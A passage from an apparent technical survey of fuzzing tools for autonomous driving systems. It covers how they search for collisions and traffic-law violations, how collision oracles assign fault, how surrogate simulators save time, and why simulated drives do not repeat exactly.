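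To address this, they first look for conflicts, which are milder and more common than near collisions. They define a conflict as the ego vehicle and another vehicle reaching the same place within 3 seconds of each other. For example, two cars that merge into one lane 2 seconds apart are in conflict, even if neither has to brake.

The search alternates between two stages. The first is a genetic algorithm much like AV-Fuzzer's, but it scores each scenario by the number of conflicts. To create new conflicts, it works on pairs of vehicles that reach the same place between 3 and 15 seconds apart. If the ego vehicle gets there first, the mutation speeds the other car up by 1 m/s for the whole approach. If the other car gets there first, the mutation slows it down by 1 m/s.

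Suppose the ego vehicle reaches a merging point after 5 seconds. Another car starts 100 metres from the point and approaches at 10 m/s, so it arrives after 10 seconds, leaving a gap of 5 seconds. If the ego vehicle's timing stays the same, raising the other car's speed to 11, 12 and then 13 m/s shrinks the gap to about 4.1, 3.3 and 2.7 seconds. After the third mutation, the pair counts as a conflict.

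After five generations, the scenario with the most conflicts goes on to the second stage, which tries to turn them into collisions. Half the time the fuzzer works on the conflict with the smallest gap, and otherwise it picks one at random. It makes sharper changes, such as cutting the other car's speed by 2 to 6 m/s in the last second before it reaches the shared place. Here the score rises with danger:

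score = average of (3 − gap) over all conflicts + (3 − smallest gap)

If two conflicts have gaps of 1 and 2 seconds, the score is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. If a mutation shortens the 1-second gap to 0.5 seconds, the score rises to 1.75 + 2.5 = 4.25.

Chen and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 on a straight road with two other cars. They compared their tool with AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT, which mutates whole patterns of manoeuvres instead of single manoeuvres. They also ran versions of their tool with parts removed to see what each part contributed. Each method had 1,600 runs, and they repeated the experiment three times.

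| Method | Collisions | Types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage search | 310 | 11 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 |
| Two-stage search without the conflict stage | 197 | 7 |
| The same, with random mutations | 123 | 4 |

AV-Fuzzer produced almost as many collisions as the two-stage search but fewer than half as many types. It found five types, the same number as on Apollo 3.5. Other methods found many more on the same road, so at least on this version of Apollo, AV-Fuzzer stopped finding new types because of how it searches. However, the types depend on how Chen and colleagues grouped the cars' movements, so their 11 types aren't comparable with Li and colleagues' five.

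The two-stage search needed 12 runs on average to find its first collision, compared with 7 for MOSAT. The last two rows of the table show that the targeted mutations mattered about as much as the conflict stage, since replacing them with random ones reduced the number of types found by another three.

Without the restriction to one road, the tool found 13 types and 178 collisions on average. Legend, which uses a language model to turn accident reports into test scenarios, found 11 types and 110 collisions. Chen and colleagues don't claim their method is better, because Legend's results depend on which accident reports it receives.

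### Spreading tests apart

A fuzzer can also avoid repeated finds by pushing tests away from one another. In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present PtoP, a tool that chooses where up to 20 other road users start. A separate method then steers them during the drive.

PtoP begins with adaptive random testing. It generates a set of random scenarios, measures how far each one is from the nearest scenario it has already run, and picks the one with the largest distance. If a scenario were a single number, and the fuzzer had already run 0 and 10, it would pick 5 over 1 or 9. This step spreads the tests out but doesn't steer them towards danger.

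PtoP then refines the chosen scenario with Stein variational gradient descent, a method from statistics that represents a probability distribution by a small set of moving points called particles. In PtoP, each particle is the starting position and heading of one road user relative to the ego vehicle. A small neural network estimates how dangerous each starting position is, and PtoP trains it further after every run. Two forces act on each particle:

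movement of a particle = pull towards more danger + push away from the other particles

If the network rates a spot just ahead of the ego vehicle as the most dangerous, the pull alone could place a cyclist, a pedestrian and a car all there. The push spreads them over several dangerous places, and another rule keeps them at least a lane's width apart.

The push acts between road users within one scenario, so it doesn't directly make tests differ from one another. That variety comes mainly from adaptive random testing, and the results are consistent with this. On CARLA's Town01 map, the full tool produced failing scenarios with an average difference of 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without adaptive random testing, the average fell to 0.301, about the same as when a genetic algorithm replaced both steps (0.300).

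Liang and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0 on four CARLA maps, with 400 runs per map and method, and repeated the experiment four times. On Town01, 23.1% of PtoP's runs ended in a violation. The rate was 21.0% for KING, which steers the other road users during the drive but starts them at random, 19.4% for MOSAT, and 18.1% for GARL, which combines a genetic algorithm with reinforcement learning. The reported improvement of "up to 27.68%" is PtoP's relative gain over GARL on this map, a difference of five percentage points.

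KING is the most informative comparison because PtoP used the same steering method in this test and differed only in how it chose the starting positions. PtoP led KING by two to four percentage points, but with only four repetitions, the lead was clearly larger than chance on just one map, Town04. There is stronger evidence that PtoP's failing scenarios vary more, since they were significantly more spread out than KING's on all four maps.

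### Returning to near misses

A drive that ends safely may still contain several moments that nearly went wrong. DriveFuzz gives the whole drive one score and keeps only one variant per cycle, so it discards most of these moments. Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, instead search the surroundings of each near miss. Their tool, Foresee, starts from a drive without a collision and works in three steps:

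1. **Forecast.** Foresee looks for road users who came near the ego vehicle and checks whether their paths crossed. If they didn't, it varies the ego vehicle's speed and rate of turning slightly and checks whether any of the resulting paths would have come within 2 metres of the other road user. It then ranks the moments by risk.
2. **Clip.** It cuts out 6 or 10 seconds around each of the riskiest moments, up to four per drive, and rebuilds the situation at the start of the clip.
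3. **Mutate.** It creates four variants of each clip by replacing a nearby vehicle with another model or changing the steering of the nearest one.

Naziri and colleagues applied Foresee to 103 drives in CARLA that InterFuser had completed without a violation. With 10-second clips, Foresee found 94 collisions on average, compared with 65 for SelfOracle, a tool that flags unusual camera images, and 33 for clips chosen at random. The gap was much smaller with Transfuser, another end-to-end system, where Foresee found 28 collisions, SelfOracle 23 and random selection 21.

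An exhaustive search of clips around every second of InterFuser's drives found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours. Foresee found 94 in 6.4 hours, about 40% as many in a tenth of the time.

Foresee can also run after another fuzzer. Naziri and colleagues ran two rounds of DriveFuzz on the InterFuser drives, then ran Foresee on the drives where DriveFuzz had found no failures. DriveFuzz found 33 failures, and Foresee found 31 more. A longer run might have found some of those 31, since DriveFuzz normally gets far more than two rounds.

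A mutation can change a car's steering to any value between full left and full right, though Naziri and colleagues describe the mutations as small. About 70 of the 94 collisions with InterFuser were side collisions with other vehicles, as one would expect if some of the steered cars drove into the ego vehicle.

The researchers also tested how well simple measures of danger predict which near misses will turn into collisions. For each of five kinds of traffic situation, they trained a classifier on the smallest time-to-collision, the distance and the relative speed. Four of the classifiers caught between 64% and 86% of the encounters that led to a collision after mutation, but the fifth caught only 31%. Most of their alarms were false, as only 12% to 41% of the encounters they flagged led to a collision. Some collisions came from encounters that looked safe on every measure, with the vehicles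 more than 150 metres apart.

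## When does a collision count as a failure of the driving system?

Unlike a memory error, a collision can be another road user's fault, so the collision oracle can report a failure when nothing is wrong with the driving system.

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at a red light and the car behind it fails to brake. The collision sensor fires, and the fuzzer saves the scenario as a finding. But the ego vehicle had stopped where it should, and it could have avoided the collision only by driving into the junction on red.

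Collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause can fill a fuzzer's results. *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* describes a baseline for the tool DoppelTest in which Apollo 7.0 drove among simulated cars that kept a constant speed and ignored both the traffic rules and each other. Huai, Chen and colleagues checked all 1,109 collisions recorded in 240 hours and judged the other car solely responsible each time. In 1,097 of them, the other car had run into the back of the ego vehicle, which was either waiting at a stop line or driving normally.

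A fuzzer that ignores collisions from behind, as scenoRITA does, would miss those that the ego vehicle provokes by braking hard for a cardboard box beside the road or by cutting in too closely.

The other 12 collisions are less clear-cut. In one, Apollo stopped at a stop sign, saw that the junction was clear and set off. Another car then ignored its own stop sign and turned at 10 m/s without slowing down. Huai and colleagues reasonably blame the other car, but a cautious driver might have waited on seeing a car approach a stop sign at that speed. The methods below assess either whether the ego vehicle was responsible or whether it could have avoided the collision, which are separate questions.

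Developers may care about both. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues report in *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system* that the robotaxi company Waymo tests its system in conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action.

### Would other settings have avoided it?

*Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) defines a collision as avoidable if the same driving system, with different settings, would not have collided in the same scenario. This definition does not require an opinion about how the car should have driven.

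They tested an industrial path planner, which lists possible paths, scores each one and picks the path with the lowest score. The score is a weighted sum, and the weights are the planner's settings. Suppose the planner considers only discomfort and danger, and both weights are 1. Driving on has a discomfort of 0 and a danger of 3, so it scores 3. Braking hard has a discomfort of 4 and a danger of 1, so it scores 5. The planner drives on and hits something. If the weight for danger were 3, driving on would score 9 and braking 7, so the planner would brake. The collision was therefore avoidable with different weights.

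The researchers compared two ways of searching for avoidable collisions. The step-by-step search, which follows industrial practice, finds a collision and then looks for weights that prevent it. The combined search changes the scenario and the weights together, looking for scenarios that are much more dangerous with the original weights than with the new ones while changing the weights as little as possible. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, sometimes where the step-by-step search found none. The step-by-step search can settle on a collision so severe that no weights would prevent it.

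Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner* that new weights that prevent one collision may not prevent any others, so they also searched for weights that prevent several collisions at once. If a planner can avoid a collision only with weights that make it drive badly elsewhere, it doesn't have an obvious bug.

The definition also misses real defects. If the perception system fails to detect a pedestrian, changing the planner's cost weights won't prevent the collision, so it counts as unavoidable. The definition can also count a collision as a failure when the system behaved correctly. If some weights made the planner run red lights, the car could escape another approaching from behind, so being rear-ended at a red light would count as avoidable.

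### What would a careful driver have done?

Another option is to replace the driving system with a model of a good human driver and see whether the model collides. *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tran, Riviere and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. Tran and colleagues prefer this method to Calò and colleagues' definition because it doesn't depend on the design of one planner or assume that every failure comes from bad settings.

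The model driver notices a hazard, takes 0.4 seconds to judge it and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then rises to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. At 20 km/h the car travels about 6.4 metres before the brakes act and stops after about 10 metres in total. At 40 km/h it needs about 24 metres to stop.

Tran and colleagues applied the model to two situations that earlier test generators had neglected. In one, an oncoming car makes a U-turn across the ego vehicle's path, and in the other it swerves into the ego vehicle's lane to pass an obstacle. In the U-turn case, the model driver notices the hazard when any corner of the other car enters the ego vehicle's side of the road. With the ego vehicle at 20 km/h and the other car at 10 km/h, the model driver collides if the U-turn begins 15 metres away but not if it begins at 16 metres.

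The researchers then picked scenarios just on the avoidable side of this boundary and ran them on Autoware, on Autoware with an added emergency brake, and on six end-to-end systems. Of 426 runs, 176 ended in a collision. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary driving, because the researchers chose scenarios in which a collision was barely avoidable. In each scenario, at least one system avoided a collision, which is some evidence that the standard is not too strict. In one U-turn scenario, with the ego vehicle at 30 km/h, Autoware collided in all three runs. The added brake, which acts when a collision is less than 2 seconds away, prevented every U-turn collision.

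The test is lenient because the model driver can brake but not steer, so a collision that only swerving could prevent counts as unavoidable. A collision that braking alone would have prevented is hard to excuse. At the red light, the model driver would be standing still like the ego vehicle, so the test correctly does not count the collision as a failure.

This test would be hard to apply to everything a fuzzer finds, because someone has to define the moment when the hazard becomes visible. That moment is different for a U-turn, a car changing lanes and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and fuzzers often produce situations for which nobody has written a definition.

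*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which describes a tool that uses language models to generate collisions, has a rule that works in any situation. It samples the last 2 seconds before impact. The collision is avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the ego vehicle had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or more clear road ahead than

*v*²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

where *v* is its speed in m/s and 6.5 m/s² is the assumed braking.

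This rule fails at the red light. When the ego vehicle is stopped, *v* is zero and the required distance is 1.5 metres. If the car is first in line, it has the whole junction ahead of it, so the collision counts as avoidable under the rule. The tool's developers treat the measure as only weak evidence that a collision exposes a correctable weakness.

### Rules of responsibility

Formal rules can also assign responsibility directly. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the company Mobileye published in 2017, defines how much room each road user must leave. A car that follows another must keep at least this gap:

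gap = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the following car, *w* the speed of the car in front and *ρ* the reaction time of the following car. The following car may accelerate at up to *a* during its reaction time and then brakes at *b* or harder. The car in front brakes no harder than *B*.

At the red light, *w* is zero. If the car behind approaches at 10 m/s, reacts in 1 second, and has *a* = 3 m/s² and *b* = 4 m/s², the minimum gap is 10 + 1.5 + 21.1, or about 33 metres. If that car comes closer than this and hits the ego vehicle, the rule correctly holds it responsible.

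But the answer depends on the constants. With a reaction time of half a second, *a* = 2 and *b* = 6, the gap shrinks to about 15 metres. A driver who is 25 metres away and hasn't begun to respond is too close under the first set of constants but safe under the second.

Some researchers instead try to learn from people which collisions count as failures of the driving system. DiaVio, a tool presented at the software testing conference ISSTA in 2024, uses a language model trained on real accident reports to diagnose violations found in simulation.

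### Letting the system drive every car

DoppelTest avoids most of this problem by running the system under test in every vehicle. Huai and colleagues argue that if two cars running Apollo collide, at least one copy of Apollo must have broken a rule or made a poor decision. Testers don't need to decide which copy was at fault, because both have the same bug.

The tool doesn't need a separate simulator. Each copy of Apollo reports its own position, and DoppelTest passes this to the other copies in place of the output of their perception modules. A genetic algorithm varies the number of cars, their routes and starting times, the pedestrians, and the timing of the traffic lights. It favours scenarios in which

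- road users come close to each other;
- the cars make many different decisions, such as stopping for a light or yielding;
- many routes cross;
- many violations occur.

DoppelTest's collision oracle holds a car responsible only if it was moving. If one car hits another that is waiting at a red light, the oracle flags only the car that hit it. With ordinary traffic, this rule would miss collisions that the ego vehicle caused by stopping in the way for no reason. In DoppelTest, the car behind also runs Apollo and should have kept its distance, so the collision is still an Apollo failure.

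In 240 hours with Apollo 7.0, on a map of a street in Sunnyvale, California, DoppelTest generated 165 scenarios with violations. The researchers checked them by hand and attributed 123 to Apollo, in eight categories:

| What Apollo did | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Reacted too late when another road user changed direction | 41 |
| Rolled slowly past a stop sign without stopping | 33 |
| Failed to plan around a slow road user moving into its path | 19 |
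| Predicted the wrong path for another road user | 12 |
| Used the opposite lane to pass an obstacle and hit a car on the way back | 9 |
| Stopped on the stop line, then drove on while the light was red | 5 |
| Tried to pass a crossing vehicle instead of giving way | 2 |
| Found no route although one existed | 2 |

The first, third, fourth, fifth and seventh rows are collisions, 83 in total. The baseline with careless traffic produced 13 times as many collisions, but none of them revealed a bug.

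In each of the other 42 scenarios, a pedestrian walked into a slow car that had the right of way. Pedestrians in DoppelTest follow fixed paths at walking speed and ignore traffic, so the argument about shared software doesn't apply to them.

One of the collisions in the fifth row involved three cars, each driven by a copy of Apollo. The first car moved partly into the opposite lane to pass a stopped car, detected an oncoming car, and stopped on the centre line to let it through. The oncoming car treated the first car as an obstacle, tried to go around it, and also got stuck on the line. The first car then classified the way as free and returned to its own lane. By then the car it had been passing was moving at 10 m/s, and the two collided. A tester would be unlikely to script this sequence by hand.

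Like scenoRITA, the method can't reveal a failure to detect someone. It also makes every driver on the road behave like Apollo, so a system could drive safely among copies of itself and still fail among people who tailgate, hesitate or wave each other through. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) also look for violations that the ego vehicle causes, but their tool, *AdvFuzz*, uses hostile traffic to provoke them. They criticise earlier tools for traffic that does not interact with the ego vehicle.

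### Traffic laws as formulas

An oracle can avoid some disputes about responsibility by checking how the ego vehicle drove instead of whether it collided with something. Traffic laws are a ready-made standard for this. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) expresses Chinese traffic laws as formulas and uses a fuzzer to search for ways to make Apollo break them.

The formulas use temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. *G* means "always", and *F*[0,3] means "at some point within the next three time steps". Article 38 allows a vehicle that has crossed the stop line to continue when the light is yellow. The formula for vehicles that have not crossed it is, slightly shortened:

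*G* (the light is yellow, and the stop line is ahead, within 3.5 metres → *F*[0,3] (speed < 0.5 km/h))

The formula requires that whenever the light is yellow and the car is just short of the line, the car nearly stops within three steps. A second formula requires a car that has already reached the line to move on.

The law itself doesn't specify the 3.5 metres or the three steps. Sun and colleagues chose them because a computer needs exact numbers, and users can change them. The choice matters because a car travelling at 30 km/h needs more than 4 metres to stop, even with hard braking. If the light turns yellow when the car is 3 metres from the line, the car can obey the formula, if at all, only by stopping beyond the line. Most drivers would rightly carry on. So the question of whether the ego vehicle had a choice also arises with traffic laws.

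Each formula also gives the fuzzer a danger score. For a speed limit of 80 km/h, a run with a top speed of 60 scores −20, and one with a top speed of 85 scores +5. A score of zero or more counts as a violation. The fuzzer takes the lower score when two conditions are joined by "and", and the higher score when they are joined by "or".

LawBreaker also works out the different ways to break each law. For example, a car can break the yellow-light rule by rushing through or by hesitating on the line. There were 82 such ways across the testable laws. For each one it has not yet found, the fuzzer keeps the scenario that came closest. This is more like AFL's corpus than DriveFuzz, which keeps only one scenario. The gain over random testing was modest. With 420 tests per run, LawBreaker found between 16 and 25 of the 82 on average, depending on the situation and the version of Apollo, while random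 tests found between 15 and 24.

Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws that Sun and colleagues could test. For instance, it hesitated at yellow lights until they turned red and drove fast in heavy rain or fog. A collision oracle would miss these violations when they didn't cause a collision.

The researchers also report 173 tests that both broke a law and caused an accident. They counted any test in which Apollo broke a law and a collision occurred. This doesn't establish that breaking the law led to the collision, or that Apollo was responsible for it.

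Of 60 rules that apply to a self-driving car, the researchers could write 57 as formulas but test only 24, mainly because the simulator lacked railway crossings and traffic lights with arrows. A few laws were too vague to write as formulas, such as an order to obey ferry staff. The researchers had to interpret others. For example, drivers may pass a flashing yellow light "after confirming safety", but the law doesn't specify what confirming involves.

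### Traffic laws as forbidden areas

*VioHawk* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) turns traffic laws into areas on the map that are forbidden at certain times. The area beyond a stop line is forbidden while the light is red, and a pedestrian crossing is forbidden while someone is on it. The ego vehicle breaks a law when any part of it enters an area while it is forbidden. VioHawk covers only laws about where and how a car moves, so it can't check the use of turn signals.

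Measuring areas also makes it easier to decide what to mutate. At regular points in a run, VioHawk calculates the area the ego vehicle could reach without hitting anything. Its danger score is the share of that area where driving would be unlawful. If the car could reach 200 square metres, of which 50 are unlawful, the score is 0.25. The fuzzer then finds the direction with the most lawful area and tries to block it, for example by adding a car there. If this removes 100 square metres of lawful area, the score rises to 0.5.

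In one example, the fuzzer boxes in the ego vehicle on a road with a double yellow line, and Apollo crosses the line to change lanes. Li and colleagues traced this to code that ruled out lane changes across a single solid line but did not account for double lines.

VioHawk and six other fuzzers, including LawBreaker and DriveFuzz, started from safe versions of 42 scenarios in which Apollo 7.0 was known to break a law. VioHawk reproduced 40 of the violations within three hours each, while none of the other tools reproduced more than 13. When tested on ten further laws, VioHawk found violations of nine in Apollo 7.0 and eight in Apollo 8.0.

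Squeezing the ego vehicle in this way is a fair test as long as the car can still brake and wait. Some of the published definitions are also too broad. VioHawk's rule against parking within 30 feet of a traffic light marks that area as forbidden once the ego vehicle's speed has been zero for a certain time. As written, the rule doesn't distinguish parking from waiting at a red light. Unless testers apply it only when the car has been told to park, the ego vehicle in the opening example could be counted as breaking a law while stopped where it should be.

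A blocked lane is even harder to judge. Suppose a lorry has broken down on a road with one lane in each direction and a double yellow line between them. If the ego vehicle passes the lorry, it enters a forbidden area, and if it waits, it eventually counts as stuck. If there were a green light ahead, LawBreaker's version of Article 38 would also flag the wait, because the formula requires the car to move off when nobody has priority over it. Huai and colleagues note that crossing the line in such a case is sometimes legal. A tester could add an exception for blocked lanes, but would have to define "blocked" to include the lorry but not a queue of cars at the next junction.

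### Comparing two runs

Metamorphic testing checks whether two related inputs produce consistent results, without defining correct behaviour. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 37 degrees to ten decimal places, but it must equal the sine of 143 degrees. If a program gives different values for the two, at least one is wrong.

For driving, the tester runs a scenario, changes something that shouldn't matter, and runs it again. Adding a parked car in a side street that the ego vehicle never enters should not change how the ego vehicle drives. Heavier rain may make it slower, but shouldn't make it faster. Similarly, PlanFuzz adds a box beside the road and reports a failure if the car stops, and Gu and colleagues run a scenario with and without fog.

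This method misses mistakes that the driving system makes consistently. If Apollo ignores a double yellow line in both sunshine and rain, the two runs agree and the test passes. The tester also has to decide how much difference between runs is acceptable, since two drives are never identical to the centimetre.

Whether a collision happens can also depend on chance. In one of Tran and colleagues' U-turn scenarios, Autoware avoided a collision in the first and third runs and collided in the second, although nothing in the scenario had changed. If the second run had included fog, a tester might have blamed the fog. A metamorphic oracle for driving therefore needs several runs of each version of a scenario, which adds simulation time.

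Comparing runs could also help to find out why a violation happened. In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers have hardly studied what causes violations. They see promise in counterfactual analysis, which tests whether the violation would still have happened if one thing had been different. This doesn't settle who was responsible. Removing the car behind would prevent the collision at the red light, and removing a pedestrian whom the ego vehicle failed to see would prevent the collision with the pedestrian, but the driving system is at fault only in the second case.

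### Oracles that disagree, and collisions that go unreported

Even simple oracles differ from one tool to the next. When Yang and colleagues prepared their comparison of fuzzers, they found these definitions in the code:

| Violation | DriveFuzz | ScenarioFuzz | TM-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck: no movement for | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Speeding: after 3 seconds, still above the limit by | any amount | any amount | more than 2 km/h |

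Two of the tools count a car that waits 40 seconds behind a delivery van as stuck, and the third does not. The DriveFuzz paper gives the tool's limit as 60 seconds, but Yang and colleagues report a default of 20. The difference matters to anyone repeating the original experiment with the default settings.

Fuzzers also differ in what they count as running a red light. DriveFuzz, ScenarioFuzz and TM-Fuzzer flag a car if it never slows almost to a stop while in the zone of a red light. AutoFuzz flags a car if its rear end crosses the stop line on red, a test taken from a public CARLA driving competition.

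In the failure in the sixth row of DoppelTest's table, Apollo stopped on top of the stop line as the light changed, then drove on while it was red. The speed test would pass the car because it had stopped, but the stop-line test would catch it because its rear crossed the line on red. Huai and colleagues were unsure how the law treats this manoeuvre and asked a police officer, who said it would earn a ticket. The speed test can also flag a driver who has done nothing wrong. For example, a car that rolls slowly towards a red light and reaches the line after the light has turned green may never slow to near zero.

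To compare the fuzzers fairly, Yang and colleagues gave them all the same oracles. They counted a red-light violation if either test detected one, set the limit for a stuck car at 60 seconds and used the strict definition of speeding. These shared definitions can still be wrong. For example, combining the two red-light tests catches the car that stops and then drives on, but it also keeps the false alarms of the speed test.

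A simulator can miss a collision even though it tracks the position of every object, because its collision detector is software and has bugs. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows a case in CARLA in which the corner of a car hits the rear wheel of a bicycle and the bicycle falls over, but the collision sensor reports nothing. In a nearly identical scenario, the sensor works.

ICSFuzz searches for collisions that the CARLA simulator fails to report by fuzzing the simulator instead of the driving system. It starts from collisions that CARLA does report, such as running into the car ahead, and changes the road users' movements in small steps. After each run, it checks whether the boxes enclosing the two road users overlapped. If they did and the sensor reported no collision, the fuzzer saves the scenario. Unlike DriveFuzz, it then continues from that scenario and stops only after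 a certain number of runs without any contact.

Fu and colleagues compared ICSFuzz with a version of DriveFuzz that used the same check. It found 10 to 20 times as many unreported collisions and seven additional types. CARLA's developers confirmed all of them, and one received an entry in the public CVE list of security flaws.

Unreported collisions seem to be rare in ordinary testing, as they made up less than 0.03% of the collisions that DriveFuzz produced. They may also do little harm during a search, because a danger score based on distance would rate the run as an extremely near miss, and the fuzzer would probably keep the scenario and mutate it further. They do more harm when developers rerun a saved scenario to check a repair, because an unreported collision then looks like a successful fix. Checking for overlapping bounding boxes as well as reading the sensor would catch most of these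 cases, but it could also raise false alarms, since a box around a cyclist contains a lot of empty space.

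## What changes when one test takes minutes and may not repeat?

Coverage-guided fuzzing works well on ordinary programs partly because runs are fast, so it hardly matters that most mutations produce nothing useful. Runs are also repeatable. An image decoder, for example, normally processes the same file the same way every time. But a simulated drive takes minutes, and a second run of the same scenario may end differently.

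### A few hundred runs a day

A fuzzer that runs a program 1,000 times a second tests 86.4 million inputs a day. One simulator completes about 576 runs a day at DriveFuzz's average of about 150 seconds a drive, which is 1/150,000 as many. AV-Fuzzer was slower, with about 330 runs in 20 hours. The 4,096 tries that lead a fuzzer to "bad!" take about four seconds at 1,000 runs a second, but would take about a week at DriveFuzz's speed.

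Simpler simulators save some of this time, but the driving system limits how much. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed scenarios from several fuzzers in Apollo's built-in light simulator. The averages still ranged from 35 seconds for scenoRITA's scenarios to 138 seconds for BehAVExplor's. Apollo's modules run in real time there, so a one-minute drive takes about a minute even on a fast computer.

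With so few runs, blind mutation is impractical, and each run has to yield more information than whether it produced something new. A danger score helps, as does ranking candidates before running them, which AutoFuzz and ScenarioFuzz do. Other tools replace some of the slow runs with something faster.

### Predicting the result instead of simulating it

A surrogate model is trained on past runs to predict the result of a simulation quickly. SAMOTA, which Haq, Shin and Briand introduced in 2022, combines surrogate models with a search for several kinds of violation at once.

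Later comparisons by other groups show little gain from SAMOTA. In *DriveTester*, Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2024) adapted it to their test platform for Apollo and ran it for two hours in each of two situations. It found 46 violations in left turns and 50 at junction crossings, while random search found 44 and 40. Their simulator does no 3D rendering, so there was less simulation time to save than in CARLA. But SAMOTA also came last in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, which tested Autoware in CARLA.

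Sorokin and colleagues tested another surrogate method, which replaces a simulation with the model's prediction only when that prediction is clear. Suppose a run fails if the car comes within 1 metre of a pedestrian, and the model's typical error is 0.5 metres. If the model predicts a gap of 3 metres, the true gap is probably between 2.5 and 3.5 metres, so the tool records a pass and skips the simulation. If the model predicts 1.2 metres, the range is 0.7 to 1.7 metres, which includes the 1-metre limit, so the tool runs the simulator.

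Their own tool, SimFusion, predicts something simpler, namely whether a cheap simulator and a detailed one would give the same verdict:

1. Run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and label each one "agree" or "disagree".
2. Train a classifier to estimate the chance of agreement from the scenario's parameters, such as the pedestrian's speed.
3. During the search, run a scenario in the cheap simulator if the estimate is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise.

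The table gives the average number of failures per search, counting only those that the detailed simulator confirmed. The researchers also grouped similar failures, and the percentages give the share of these groups that each method found.

| Situation (search time) | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses (3 hours) | 17 (23%) | 76 (60%) | 164 (11%) | 247 (94%) |
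| Car cuts in (2.5 hours) | 0 (0%) | 129 (83%) | 88 (17%) | 177 (100%) |
| Highway lane change (6 hours) | 6 (22%) | 16 (77%) | 37 (55%) | 44 (88%) |

The surrogate more than doubled the number of failures found in two of the three situations, but it found fewer groups of failures than the detailed simulator in all three. It mostly produced more examples of the same failures.

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. The classifier seems to explain only a small part of this gain, although Sorokin and colleagues credit it. In their own comparison, SimFusion beat a version that chose the simulator at random for each scenario by just 17% to 22%. Speed doesn't explain much either. In the cut-in situation, SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests than the detailed simulator alone, but 58% of its tests failed, compared with 40% for the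 detailed simulator. Mixing the two simulators seems to have led the search to more dangerous scenarios, but the experiment doesn't show why.

The method also needs training runs, which took 7.4 hours to collect for Autoware. Spreading that time over six searches raised the time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. Counting it all against a single three-hour search would raise it to about 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds for the detailed simulator alone. SimFusion also misses failures. When the researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed in the pedestrian situation and 16% on the highway.

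### Running simulators in parallel

Testers can also run many simulators at once. Cheng and colleagues built their platform for this, and Yang and colleagues put each fuzzer in a software container to run several side by side. Their comparison of five fuzzers still took over 500 hours of experiments.

Running simulations in parallel narrows the gap with ordinary fuzzing but doesn't close it. A hundred copies of DriveFuzz's simulator would complete 57,600 runs a day, while a single fuzzer running 1,000 inputs a second would complete 1,500 times as many. A search that learns from earlier results also can't run all its tests at once, because each generation of scenarios depends on the previous generation's scores.

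### Why the same scenario can end differently

A flaky test can give different results even when neither the test nor the software has changed. Flaky tests also occur in ordinary software, and *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) describes a tool that detects them while fuzzing web services. They are much harder to avoid in driving tests.

Some variation is deliberate. A simulator may drop weak laser readings at random, or let background drivers choose their actions by chance. Testers can repeat these choices by fixing the random seed, the number from which the program derives them. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, list several sources of variation that a seed doesn't control:

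- **Task order.** A simulator renders images, calculates physics and moves traffic at the same time, and the order in which these tasks finish can change. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine 4, a game engine whose designers cared more about fast graphics than about exact repetition.
- **Rounding.** Computers round fractions, so the order of an addition can change its last digits. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results.
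- **Real time.** If part of the simulator uses the computer's clock instead of the simulated time, a slow or busy machine can change the result. Parallel runs on one machine could make this worse.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also names physics calculations and image enhancement as possible causes.

The driving system also adds variation. Huai and colleagues found that the planning modules of Apollo and Autoware always give the same output for the same input. But each system's modules run at their own pace and exchange messages, so the planner may use the newest position report in one run and a slightly older one in the next. At 15 m/s, a report that is a tenth of a second older puts the car 1.5 metres further back.

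To find where the differences begin, Osikowicz and colleagues recorded every sensor reading and driving command in repeated runs of 220 short CARLA scenarios. An end-to-end neural network, TransFuser++, drove the car. No scenario repeated exactly, and in 217 of them the runs had diverged by the third sensor reading, about a tenth of a second into the drive. The differences therefore came mainly from the simulator's start-up, and the network was responding to inputs that already differed.

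Small differences then grow. The researchers compared two runs step by step and multiplied the similarity values. After 12 seconds, the average product was below 10%. Those 12 seconds contain 480 readings and commands, so a similarity of 99.5% at each would give about the same product. But even a half-percent difference can determine whether another car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle or behind it.

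### How often the verdict changes

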